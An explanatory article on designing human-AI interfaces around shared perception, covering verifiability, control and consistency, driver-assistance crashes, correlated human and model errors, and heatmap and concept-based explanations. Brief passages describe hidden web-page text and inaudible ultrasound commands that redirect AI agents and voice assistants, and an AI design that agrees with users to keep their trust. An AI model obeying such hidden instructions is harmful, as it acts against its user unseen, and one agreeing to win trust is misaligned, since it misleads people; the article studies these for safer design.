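# Designing human-AI interfaces for verification, control and consistency with what people perceive

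## What does it mean to build human-AI communication on shared perceptions?

Human-AI interface design is the branch of human-computer interaction that deals with what an AI system shows its users and what they can do in response. Much of it concerns supervision, because the usual safeguard against machine error is a person who reviews the output and corrects it, such as a pathologist who reads slides alongside a diagnostic model or a driver in a car that steers itself on the motorway. This safeguard often fails because the person misses the error, suspects one where there is none, or has no time left to act. *People and AI See Things Differently* (Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman, 2019), a short workshop paper from the CHI conference, argues that a fundamental cause of these failures is a mismatch in perception. People and AI systems take in different things and reason about them differently,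 and the person in charge may not know where the differences lie.

### The stopped fire truck

Amershi and colleagues' plainest example is driver assistance in cars. Many systems of the time focused on moving objects and ignored stationary ones. A driver who sees a fire truck stopped in the lane may assume that the car detects it too, and wait for the car to brake. They argue that drivers who knew the car often misses stationary objects would be better able to predict the failure and take over.

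*Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, uses the car's data to reconstruct a crash of this kind in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla running Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, was following another vehicle. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes and revealed a fire truck parked across the Tesla's lane with its emergency lights flashing. Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. It detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning. The car hit the truck at about 31 mph, without injuring anyone.

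The details complicate the 2019 diagnosis. The driver told investigators that he never saw the truck, so he cannot have been counting on the car to see it. He also knew that the car did not fully drive itself, and he called "Autopilot" an inaccurate name. The owner's manual warned of almost exactly this situation, but he had not read it. Above all, he was not watching the road. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance, his use of the system against the manufacturer's guidance, and a design that let him disengage from driving.

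A wrong belief about the car may still have contributed indirectly, since a driver who expects the car to cope has a reason to look away. Evidence from a larger set of crashes supports this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, reviewed 956 reported Tesla crashes and found 467 of them relevant to its inquiry. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. For 109 crashes in which the car hit something ahead of it, investigators could measure how long the hazard had been in view. In 59 of them, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much, but it also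 blamed weak monitoring of drivers' attention. Crash records of this sort cannot show how much each contributed.

The problem persists in cars without a supervising driver. In July 2026, the same regulator identified a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews and demanded a solution from the manufacturers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). With nobody at the wheel, the firefighters around the car have to predict what it will do.

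### Wrong mental models and the overlap

Users form a mental model of an AI system, a set of beliefs about what it can do and where it fails. They tend to base these beliefs on their own perception, which is a poor guide. Amazon's Alexa speakers once began laughing unprompted, and the company found that they were registering the command "Alexa, laugh" in rooms that seemed quiet. Conversely, a person recognises a siren as a sign of an emergency, while an automated assistant needs specific training to do so. Researchers have measured such differences in some detail, but the argument depends only on their existence.

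As a result, people can trust a system too much or too little. Amershi and colleagues describe doctors who overestimate what a diagnostic system perceives and follow it when it is wrong, and pilots who distrusted systems that had far more sensor data than any human, sometimes causing deadly collisions.

*Shared perception* here means what both a person and an AI system can perceive in a situation, such as a visible region of an image or a passage of text. The paper's one diagram shows this as the overlap between human perception and AI perception, labelled "common perception". The proposal is for people and AI systems to communicate within this overlap, though the AI may use any information to reach its answer. A model might detect a tumour by features that no pathologist could name, as long as it presents the finding as a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the slide, so that the pathologist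 can inspect the same cells. A car that senses its surroundings with lidar, which measures distance by laser, can highlight detected objects on a picture of the road.

According to the paper, engineers should not simply build machines that perceive as people do, because the mismatch is also useful. People and machines that perceive differently are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so together they can reach *complementary performance*, which means doing better than either does alone. The paper cites an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis in which pairing a human with a machine cut the human error rate by as much as 85 percent. But the partnership was simulated, and the figure holds only if the pair can accurately tell whose answer to follow each time. Because that is the difficult part, the figure is best taken as a ceiling.

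The paper draws two design principles from this. Designers should ground interaction in the perceptive capabilities that people and AI share. Where differences in perception lead the person and the AI to different conclusions, the system should make it easy for the person to verify the AI's output.

The Culver City crash exposes a gap in the principle about verification. The principle applies when two conclusions differ, but neither the driver nor the car had detected the truck until the last half second, so there was no disagreement to resolve. A display of detected objects would have shown an empty lane. To learn anything from it, the driver would have had to compare the screen with the road and notice that something was missing from the screen, which is much harder than checking a mark that is displayed.

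Even with communication inside the overlap, the paper lists five challenges to verification:

- The person needs enough evidence from the system, or enough understanding of it, to check the output at all.
- The person needs time, which a doctor reading a medical image may have and a driver taking over from an autonomous car may not.
- Too much or too little trust interferes with checking, so users may need a training phase in which they learn what the system can and cannot do.
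- Models are inconsistent over time, since a retrained model can make fewer mistakes overall and yet fail on cases that it used to get right.
- Some judgements are subjective or have no observable correct answer, such as a prediction of whether a defendant will commit another crime.

### Verifiability, control and consistency

The paper asks designers and AI researchers to develop patterns that provide verifiability, control and consistency, but it does not define the three terms. *Verifiability* is how well a person can determine whether an AI output is correct, given the evidence and time available. *Control* is a person's ability to direct, correct, interrupt or override the system. *Consistency* means that the system's behaviour stays predictable to the user across similar cases and model updates. A failure of either verifiability or control can lead to *overreliance*, which from here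 on means accepting an AI output that is wrong, a narrower sense than the crash investigators'.

A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose an AI marks a suspected tumour on a slide. The output is verifiable because the mark sits on a clear group of cells, and the pathologist can zoom in and see that they are benign. But if the software has already sent the diagnosis to the patient's record and offers no way to withdraw it, the pathologist has no control. And if last month's version left such cells unmarked, the system isn't consistent either.

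Now suppose the software reports only "malignant" for the whole slide, with a button to overrule it. The pathologist has full control but no basis for deciding when to overrule the software. If the verdicts also vary between slides that look alike, experience with the system will not provide that basis.

A third version of the software is consistent. It always marks inflamed tissue as suspicious, so a pathologist who has worked with it for a while can predict how it will mark the next slide. But its marks could still be too coarse to show which cells they refer to, and it could still file its report without the pathologist's approval.

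Consistency in this sense means that the system's behaviour matches the user's expectations, even if its inner workings change. In an example from Amershi and colleagues, retraining may change how much a model relies on radar and inaudible sound, as long as the system still appears to work consistently to the user. A retrained tumour model might likewise rely less on the shape of cell nuclei and more on a stain texture that no pathologist can see. It is consistent if slides that look alike to the pathologist still get similar marks. Even an unchanged model is inconsistent if it gives different marks to two slides that look identical because they came from different scanners.

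One risk of this standard, which the paper does not discuss, is that a model's behaviour can stay the same while the reasons for it change. If the retrained model now depends on a quirk of the hospital's scanner, the pathologist's expectations will hold until the hospital replaces the scanner, and the model's behaviour before then will give no warning.

### Older foundations

Much of this was studied earlier in research on control rooms, household devices and ordinary conversation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic work cited in the 2019 paper, is about the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator to monitor the machine and do the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Skills decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be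 an inexperienced one by the time something goes wrong. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who has to take over suddenly acts on minimal information. Based on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge also put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when little is happening.

Amershi and colleagues say that failures of human-AI systems go beyond these ironies, but the case of the Culver City driver fits Bainbridge's account at least as well as theirs. *The ironies of automation*, a review written about thirty years after Bainbridge's account, found that the ironies persisted even though machines had become faster and more reliable.

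Bainbridge argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and criteria, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even where this is less efficient. The 2019 paper requires less on this point, since the computer can use any method as long as it presents evidence in a form that both it and the person can perceive. For example, a pathologist can check a heatmap against the cells themselves without following the computation behind it. When the output is a long chain of reasoning, there may be nothing independent to check it against, which makes Bainbridge's stricter requirement harder to avoid.

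In *Cognitive Engineering*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1986) describes two gulfs between a person's goals, which are psychological, and a device, which has physical controls and states. The gulf of execution separates what the person wants from the actions the device accepts. The gulf of evaluation separates the device's state from the person's judgement of whether it has done what they wanted. For example, someone running a bath cares about temperature and flow, but old-fashioned taps control hot and cold water separately. Norman's refrigerator was harder to control because its two controls affected each other, their labels suggested they were independent, and the effect of any change took 24 hours to become clear.

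Control, as defined above, largely means crossing the gulf of execution, and verifiability largely means crossing the gulf of evaluation. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) also distinguishes interfaces that put the objects of interest on the screen, where people act on them, from interfaces in which users converse with the system about a world they cannot see. For example, a heatmap on a slide keeps the tissue in view, unlike a written summary of the slide.

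Norman's remedy fits AI less well than his description does. Because users form their mental model from what the system presents, he says designers should make that presentation convey a clear and coherent model of how the system works. This assumes that the designer has such a model, but the designer of a system that learns from data may not. For example, the 2019 paper mentions a classifier that can learn to recognise husky dogs by the snow on the ground, which no designer intended.

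The word "ground" in the paper's principles also has a technical meaning in the study of conversation, though the paper does not cite that work. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need to act together, and grounding as the process of adding to it. A speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of understanding, such as a nod, a relevant answer or a gesture, until both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. In one example, someone asked to describe the colour of a flower in a photograph points and replies, "You mean this one". Pointing takes almost no effort when two people share the same surroundings, but it is difficult or impossible when they do not. A heatmap gives a machine a way to point.

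Common ground in this sense is more than the overlap in the 2019 diagram. Two parties can perceive the same fire truck, but they cannot coordinate on it if neither knows that the other perceives it. A display of detected objects tells the driver what the car has registered, but the car also needs evidence of what the driver has noticed. In the Culver City car, Autopilot relied on the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The NTSB had already concluded, after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, that this was a poor measure of engagement, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

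## How differently do people and AI systems perceive the same things?

People and AI systems may differ in what they can sense, what they pick out of a scene, and which features they use to reach a judgement. An interface can help with each of these differences, but each needs a different remedy.

### Three kinds of mismatch

In some cases an AI system detects something that people cannot. Amershi and colleagues mention researchers who gave commands to voice assistants by ultrasound. The people in the room heard nothing, and the assistant could not tell that the commands didn't come from a real user. AI agents, which are systems that plan and take a series of actions with tools such as a browser, have a similar problem with text. An agent may read a web page's underlying code, including text that the browser never displays, so it can receive instructions that its user never sees. The user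 can't find these instructions by watching the screen more closely, so the system has to show them, for instance by listing every command it has received.

In other cases people notice what the AI misses. A sticker on a road sign can make an autonomous car's vision system miss the sign, while a driver still sees it. The person has the evidence but needs to find out that the AI lacks it.

The third possibility is that people and AI systems receive the same input but rely on different features. The 2019 paper's example of a dog classifier that used snow comes from an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked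 like. (Amershi and colleagues describe snow as the cue for huskies, but in the experiment it was the cue for wolves.) This kind of mismatch is hard to notice because the answers are usually right. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten trusted the classifier, and only 12 mentioned snow as a cue it might be using.

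Researchers can compare how people and image classifiers perceive objects by using images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People go by shape about 96 percent of the time, whereas many standard image classifiers lean towards texture. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on this test and five others. The models had the same architecture, size and training data, and differed only in the balance between two training goals, labelling images and modelling what images look like. On all six tests, the most human-like model was trained with a mixture of the two goals. So the features a model relies on depend partly on how it is trained, and developers can change them.

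### Machines err like other machines

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared the mistakes of people and machines on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck. Crowd workers had labelled each photo three times, with 82 to 83 percent accuracy. Thirteen classifiers trained on such labels were 84.5 to 90 percent accurate.

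The classifiers learned from these workers' labels, but their mistakes resembled one another's far more than they resembled the workers' mistakes. Liu and colleagues scored how well a classifier's right and wrong answers matched those of another classifier or a person, on a scale where two unrelated sources would score 0.5. Classifiers scored 0.59 or higher against each other and 0.46 to 0.49 against people. The finding held when the researchers trained the classifiers on different workers' labels and when they used different network designs.

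Carelessness may explain some of the difference, since a worker who clicks "frog" by accident makes an error that no machine will share, but it does not explain why people outperformed the machines on exactly those photos where the machines had low confidence. Photos that people found hard, judging by how long they took or how much they disagreed, were also hard for machines, but those that were hard for machines were often easy for people.

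Language models also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. More capable models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found this pattern even after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are especially similar among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Because of this overlap, a second AI is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

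### Why different errors can help a team

Suppose a pathologist and an AI each misjudge 10 slides out of 100. If they misjudge the same 10, the team gets those wrong too, and no disagreement alerts anyone to the errors.

If a pathologist and an AI each misjudge 10 of 100 slides, but never the same slide, they agree correctly on 80 and disagree on 20. Someone who always knew which was right would make no errors. Someone who tossed a coin over each disagreement would make about 10, as many as the pathologist or the AI alone. Choosing correctly in 15 of the 20 disagreements would leave five errors, but choosing correctly in only eight would leave 12, more than either makes alone.

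Liu and colleagues' results follow this pattern. One of their classifiers was 85.0 percent accurate. With a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either partner gives it, adding a person who scored 81.9 percent would raise accuracy to 95.8 percent. Adding the best machine partner would raise it only to 92.3 percent, although that machine scored 90.0 percent alone. When Liu and colleagues tried a realistic rule that replaced the classifier's low-confidence answers with the person's, the gain from adding the person fell from 10.9 percentage points to 5.1.

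Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions from tasks that matter for overseeing AI, such as spotting deception or an agent's unsafe plan. Panels of three people were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. Only the panels were right on 12.7 percent of the questions, and only the model on 15.5 percent. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would raise accuracy to 78.0 percent, which is 12.7 points above the model alone and 15.5 points above the panels alone. In general, choosing between the answers of two members of a pair can improve on the better member's score by at most the smaller of these two shares.

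The two models' errors also overlapped more with each other than with people's. Errors correlated at 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and at 0.41 between people and models. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so everyday tasks may offer a smaller opportunity.

To beat the model alone, a chooser would have to pick correctly on more than 55 percent of the questions where only one side was right. Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules in 260 configurations, and the best rule in each scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source, probably because confidence was a poor guide to which answer was correct. A correct answer from Sonnet had a 73 percent chance of having a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, where 50 percent would mean that confidence was unrelated to correctness. When agreement among the human raters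 was used as the measure of confidence, the figure was 64 percent. In Liu and colleagues' study, the classifiers' confidence tracked their accuracy closely, which would explain why a simple rule worked there.

### What the breast-cancer result measured

*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) is the source of the claim that a human and a machine together can cut human errors by as much as 85 percent. Their system won a competition to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The competition used 270 slides for training and 130 for testing, and the organisers also had one pathologist examine the test slides.

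The competition scored entries by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The system scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966, and their combined predictions 0.995. Wang and colleagues treated the distance from a perfect score as the error rate, so combining the predictions reduced the pathologist's error rate from 3.4 to 0.52 percent, a drop of about 85 percent. This rate measures wrongly ranked pairs of slides, not misdiagnosed patients.

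The partnership was also idealised, because the pathologist and the system judged the slides separately and their judgments were combined afterwards. The pathologist never had to decide whether to believe the system's judgment, so the experiment did not test whether a pair can tell whose judgment to follow. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guidance on how to do so.

*Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, a review of the field, reports that the best algorithms alone had reached an AUC of 0.994 by the end of the competition. This almost equals the result of the 2016 pairing of pathologist and algorithm, so within months algorithms alone had achieved most of the improvement that the pathologist had added. The review also reports an AUC of only 0.810 for pathologists working under time pressure, which suggests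 that the unhurried pathologist's result overstates how well pathologists perform in routine practice.

But real pathologists have benefited from working with an algorithm. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role*, another review, describes a study by Steiner and colleagues in which six pathologists read 70 slides with and without an algorithm that outlined suspicious regions. Pathologists using the algorithm were more accurate than either the pathologists or the algorithm alone. They found 91 percent of the smallest tumour deposits instead of 83 percent, and they worked faster on those slides. This reduced misses by roughly half, well short of an 85 percent reduction, but the pathologists achieved it using outlines on tissue they could inspect for themselves.

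### How AligNet moves vision models toward human judgements

Developers can also reduce the mismatch itself. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) introduced AligNet, a method for making vision models group images more the way people do, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

A vision model turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and images with similar vectors count as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that these models capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. In one standard model, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People put lizards with other animals. The method corrects this in four steps:

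1. The researchers started from an existing set of human judgements covering 1,854 objects. In each trial, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out, which reveals the two that the person finds most alike.
2. They made a teacher model from a large pretrained vision model by learning a transformation of its vectors, x′ = Wx + b, so that the similarities between the new vectors predicted the human choices. The teacher learned a probability for each of the three possible choices, and so also learned where people are unsure. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, to preserve the distinctions the model already made well.
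3. They used the teacher to generate labels. After sorting the photos of ImageNet, a large image collection, into clusters of similar images, they repeatedly drew two photos from one cluster and one from another. For each trio they recorded the teacher's probabilities. This gave them as many simulated human judgements as they needed.
4. They retrained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings.

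To measure the effect of retraining, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. On trios from broadly different categories, the original models matched the majority's choice in 36 to 57 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The retrained models matched it in 66 to 69 percent. Single participants matched the majority of the others only 62 percent of the time. The retrained models could exceed this because a model trained on typical opinion can predict the majority better than one individual does. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 93.5 percent, which is a relative gain on this test from a starting point not far above chance.

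Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On these broad comparisons, its correlation with how long people took to decide rose from almost zero to about 0.5. The retrained models were also better at ordinary tasks. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and on natural photos that tend to fool models it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

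All of these tests examine models on their own, so they do not show that a person supervising a retrained model would catch more of its errors. A model that agrees with people about broad similarities, such as grouping lizards with other animals, could still use snow in the background to recognise a wolf.

### Similarity depends on context

AligNet gives each image a fixed position, but human judgements of similarity depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When people see these pictures alongside one of a deer, they pick the canoe, because the deer draws attention to the animals.

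Born and colleagues added a component that uses the context picture to change how much each feature counts when the model compares the other three. This improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15 percent over a version that ignored context. Models that had already gone through AligNet also improved, so a fixed map of human similarity had not captured the effect of context. For designers, this means the overlap between human and AI perception depends on the task. A pathologist looking for tumours and one checking staining quality would group the same slides differently.

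Other research suggests that recent models already represent much of what people perceive. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that handle both images and text to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photos from 1 to 9. They converted the ratings into a map with eight dimensions, rotated and stretched it to fit human data, and checked how well each dimension matched one that people use. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for hue, on a scale from red to green. The hue correlation rose to 0.80 when the map had ten dimensions, so the model's ratings did contain some information about hue.

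Maps from two of the models even predicted how people sort rocks into categories better than a map made from human similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues take this to mean that the models capture a cleaned-up version of human perception. But most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the map made from them was noisy. The method also stretches each map to fit, so it shows that a model has the same dimensions as people, but not that it gives them the same importance. For example, a model could register both the wolf and the snow, as a person does, and still base its decision on the snow.

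### Should the overlap grow?

Amershi and colleagues left open whether the overlap between what people and AI systems perceive must grow until it covers nearly everything people can perceive. Expanding the overlap seems to have no downside when the AI is missing something that people notice. A car that learns to detect parked fire trucks perceives more of what its driver does and can still use its lidar. AligNet's better accuracy on ordinary tasks suggests that learning how people organise the world can help in a similar way.

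Agreement in verdicts can be a drawback, though. If the AI made exactly the same mistakes as the pathologist, no disagreement would expose them. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that perfect alignment may not always be desirable, since human judgement has many flaws. Their method also made differently trained models much more alike. If the models' errors converged as well, the models would be less useful as checks on each other.

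Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, model mathematically the conflict between correcting people and earning their trust. They assume that people follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When unsure, people follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases they feel confident about. An AI that corrects people where they are weak may therefore lose their trust by contradicting them elsewhere, while an AI that agrees with them earns trust but gives poor advice. They proved that, in general, a single model cannot be the best at both correcting people and earning their trust. They then simulated teams that classified photos of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which people often confuse. Working alone, the simulated people were right 65.1 percent of the time.

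| How the AI was trained | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| To agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| For accuracy on all photos | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| For accuracy where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| For the accuracy of the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| As two models, one that agrees and one that corrects, with automatic switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People did worse with the agreeable AI than without help. Switching between two models gave the best team, but the AI alone did better still. Only the AIs trained for people's weak spots or for team performance achieved complementary performance. These results depend on the assumed rule for trust. Accuracy figures also miss a drawback of the switching design, which is that when a system agrees with people to keep their trust, its agreement is not evidence that they are right.

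AI help can also make people's mistakes overlap more with the AI's. Shi and colleagues gave some raters AI help, in one version as three candidate answers with short reasons. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, panels with this help were right 20.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.7 percent for panels without help. On the questions Sonnet got right, the help raised accuracy by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, so a designer who looked only at the total would have missed that people had begun to repeat the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, or showing them evidence without a verdict.

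## How can an AI show its evidence in a form people can perceive?

For people to judge an AI's evidence for themselves, the system has to translate that evidence into something they can see or read. Designers have mostly used heatmaps on images, outlines around detected objects, named concepts and, more recently, written descriptions of a model's internal activity. Such a display has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually used, and people have to be able to read it correctly. An unfaithful display that is easy to read is probably worse than a confusing one, because it gives people no reason to doubt it.

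### How a heatmap works

The colours of a heatmap show how much each part of the image contributed to the model's answer. RISE, a method that Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko published in 2018, works this out from the model's scores alone:

1. Lay a coarse grid over the image and hide each cell with a probability of one half, blurring the edges of the hidden cells.
2. Give the model the partly hidden image and record its score for the answer in question, such as "wolf".
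3. Repeat this several thousand times with new random masks.
4. For each pixel, average the scores from the rounds in which it was visible.

The value at pixel x is S(x) = (1/pN) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(x). Here I is the image, Mᵢ is the i-th mask (1 where the image is visible, 0 where it is hidden), f is the model's score, N is the number of masks and p is the chance that a pixel is visible.

If the wolf classifier that relied on snow scores an image 0.9 for "wolf" when the snow is visible and 0.1 when it is hidden, the snow's average score is 0.9. The wolf's head and every other region appear about equally often with the snow and without it, so their averages are about 0.5. The snow's higher average correctly identifies it as the region the classifier relied on.

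But averaging also loses information. Imagine two tumour models and a slide with two suspicious clusters of cells. The first model scores the slide 0.9 if either cluster is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The second scores it 0.9 only if both are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The clusters average 0.9 and the rest of the slide 0.7 for the first model, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for the second. Heatmap software usually stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, so the two maps would look identical. A pathologist who decides that one cluster is benign needs to know which model produced the map, because the first would still classify the slide as malignant based on the other cluster, while the second would not.

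### Some heatmaps barely depend on the model

Other methods use the network's internal values to calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the higher layers, nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change a great deal. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has learned nothing about the objects. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test.

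On a pathology slide, a map that traces the edges of cell nuclei would look sensible whatever the model had learned. RISE is less prone to this problem because a model that gives different scores gets a different map. However, RISE uses images with pieces missing, and a model may give odd scores for these because it saw few or none in training.

People read the display well when the evidence is simple. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed their students which patches of each photo had driven the wolf classifier's prediction, the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25 out of 27, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Snow is easy to recognise as a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. A highlighted patch of tissue is more ambiguous, because the highlighting shows where the evidence is but not whether the model used the shape of the nuclei or the texture of the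 stain.

### Outlines and named concepts

An outline around a detected object is less ambiguous. The car's software produces it as part of driving, and a driver can compare it with the road at a glance. But the outline alone doesn't show where the software predicts the object will go. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her previous movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A display of detected objects could have shown an outline around her for most of that time. The safety driver was not watching the road, so a better display might not have helped. But an attentive driver would have needed to see the predicted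 path as well as the outline to know that the car was not going to stop.

Named concepts can show what a model found as well as where it found it. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced *concept bottleneck models*, which reach an answer in two stages. Given a knee X-ray, such a model first scores features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then calculates the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor who sees that the score for bone spurs is wrong can change it, and the model recalculates the severity. The display therefore lets the doctor check the model's answer and gives them some control over it. In the team's tests, correcting the concept scores made the final answers more accurate, although the corrections came from existing labels, not from doctors at work.

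Anita Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that concept scores can carry information their labels don't describe, so the display can be unfaithful even though the second stage receives only those scores. The difference between a score of 0.83 and one of 0.87 for bone spurs means little to a doctor, but training can lead the model to use such differences to encode other information about the image. The doctor then reads "bone spurs", while the calculation also uses this unnamed information. Restricting the scores to yes or no reduces this leakage, but lowers accuracy somewhat if the named concepts are not enough for the task. Someone also has to choose and label the concepts in advance, which excludes any evidence that people have no word for.

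### Can people understand the features a model forms for itself?

Most vision models have no such bottleneck and learn their own features during training. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people can understand those features.

Earlier studies showed people example images for a feature and asked which of two new images also activated it. Colin and colleagues found that people could often answer by elimination. When they replaced the helpful examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants were right 60 percent of the time for one model and 53.6 percent for another, instead of the expected 50 percent. Because this difference varied by model, the old scores were also not comparable between models.

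They therefore designed two tasks without answer options. In both, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photos that strongly activated the feature, with RISE heatmaps showing where it was active in the photos. In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photo. In the second, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

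To find features to test, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for each model, a second network that rewrites the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few dozen features from a list of thousands. For each of 559 photos, they picked the three features that contributed most to the model's classification. They collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed checks for attention and understanding.

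All six models were vision transformers, a standard design. Two were supervised, meaning they had learned from labelled photos. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. These four were about the size of ViT-B, the larger supervised model.

| Model | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Plausibility of descriptions (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
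|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Plausibility here means how well a description matched the parts of the photos where the feature was active. CLIP scored the matches and was also one of the models being tested, but six other scoring models gave similar results.

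People understood the features of every foundation model less well than those of ViT-B, on both tasks. They also judged their own understanding poorly. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last for locating features and for agreement, and second to last for plausibility. Across the models, confidence correlated only weakly with either measure of the descriptions (0.34 and 0.30). Developers often ask users whether an explanation was clear, but these results suggest that users' answers are weak evidence of whether they read it correctly.

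The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers scored the clicks against RISE heatmaps, the kind participants had studied. When they rescored the clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook the smaller supervised model. So part of the apparent difference between models may come from the heatmap method.

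### What makes a feature readable?

The best predictor was locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small area of the image. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with how well people located features and at 0.99 with the plausibility of their descriptions. Diffuse features are harder to interpret because people have to guess what the coloured areas have in common. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and people located its features much better than those of its predecessor, DINOv2.

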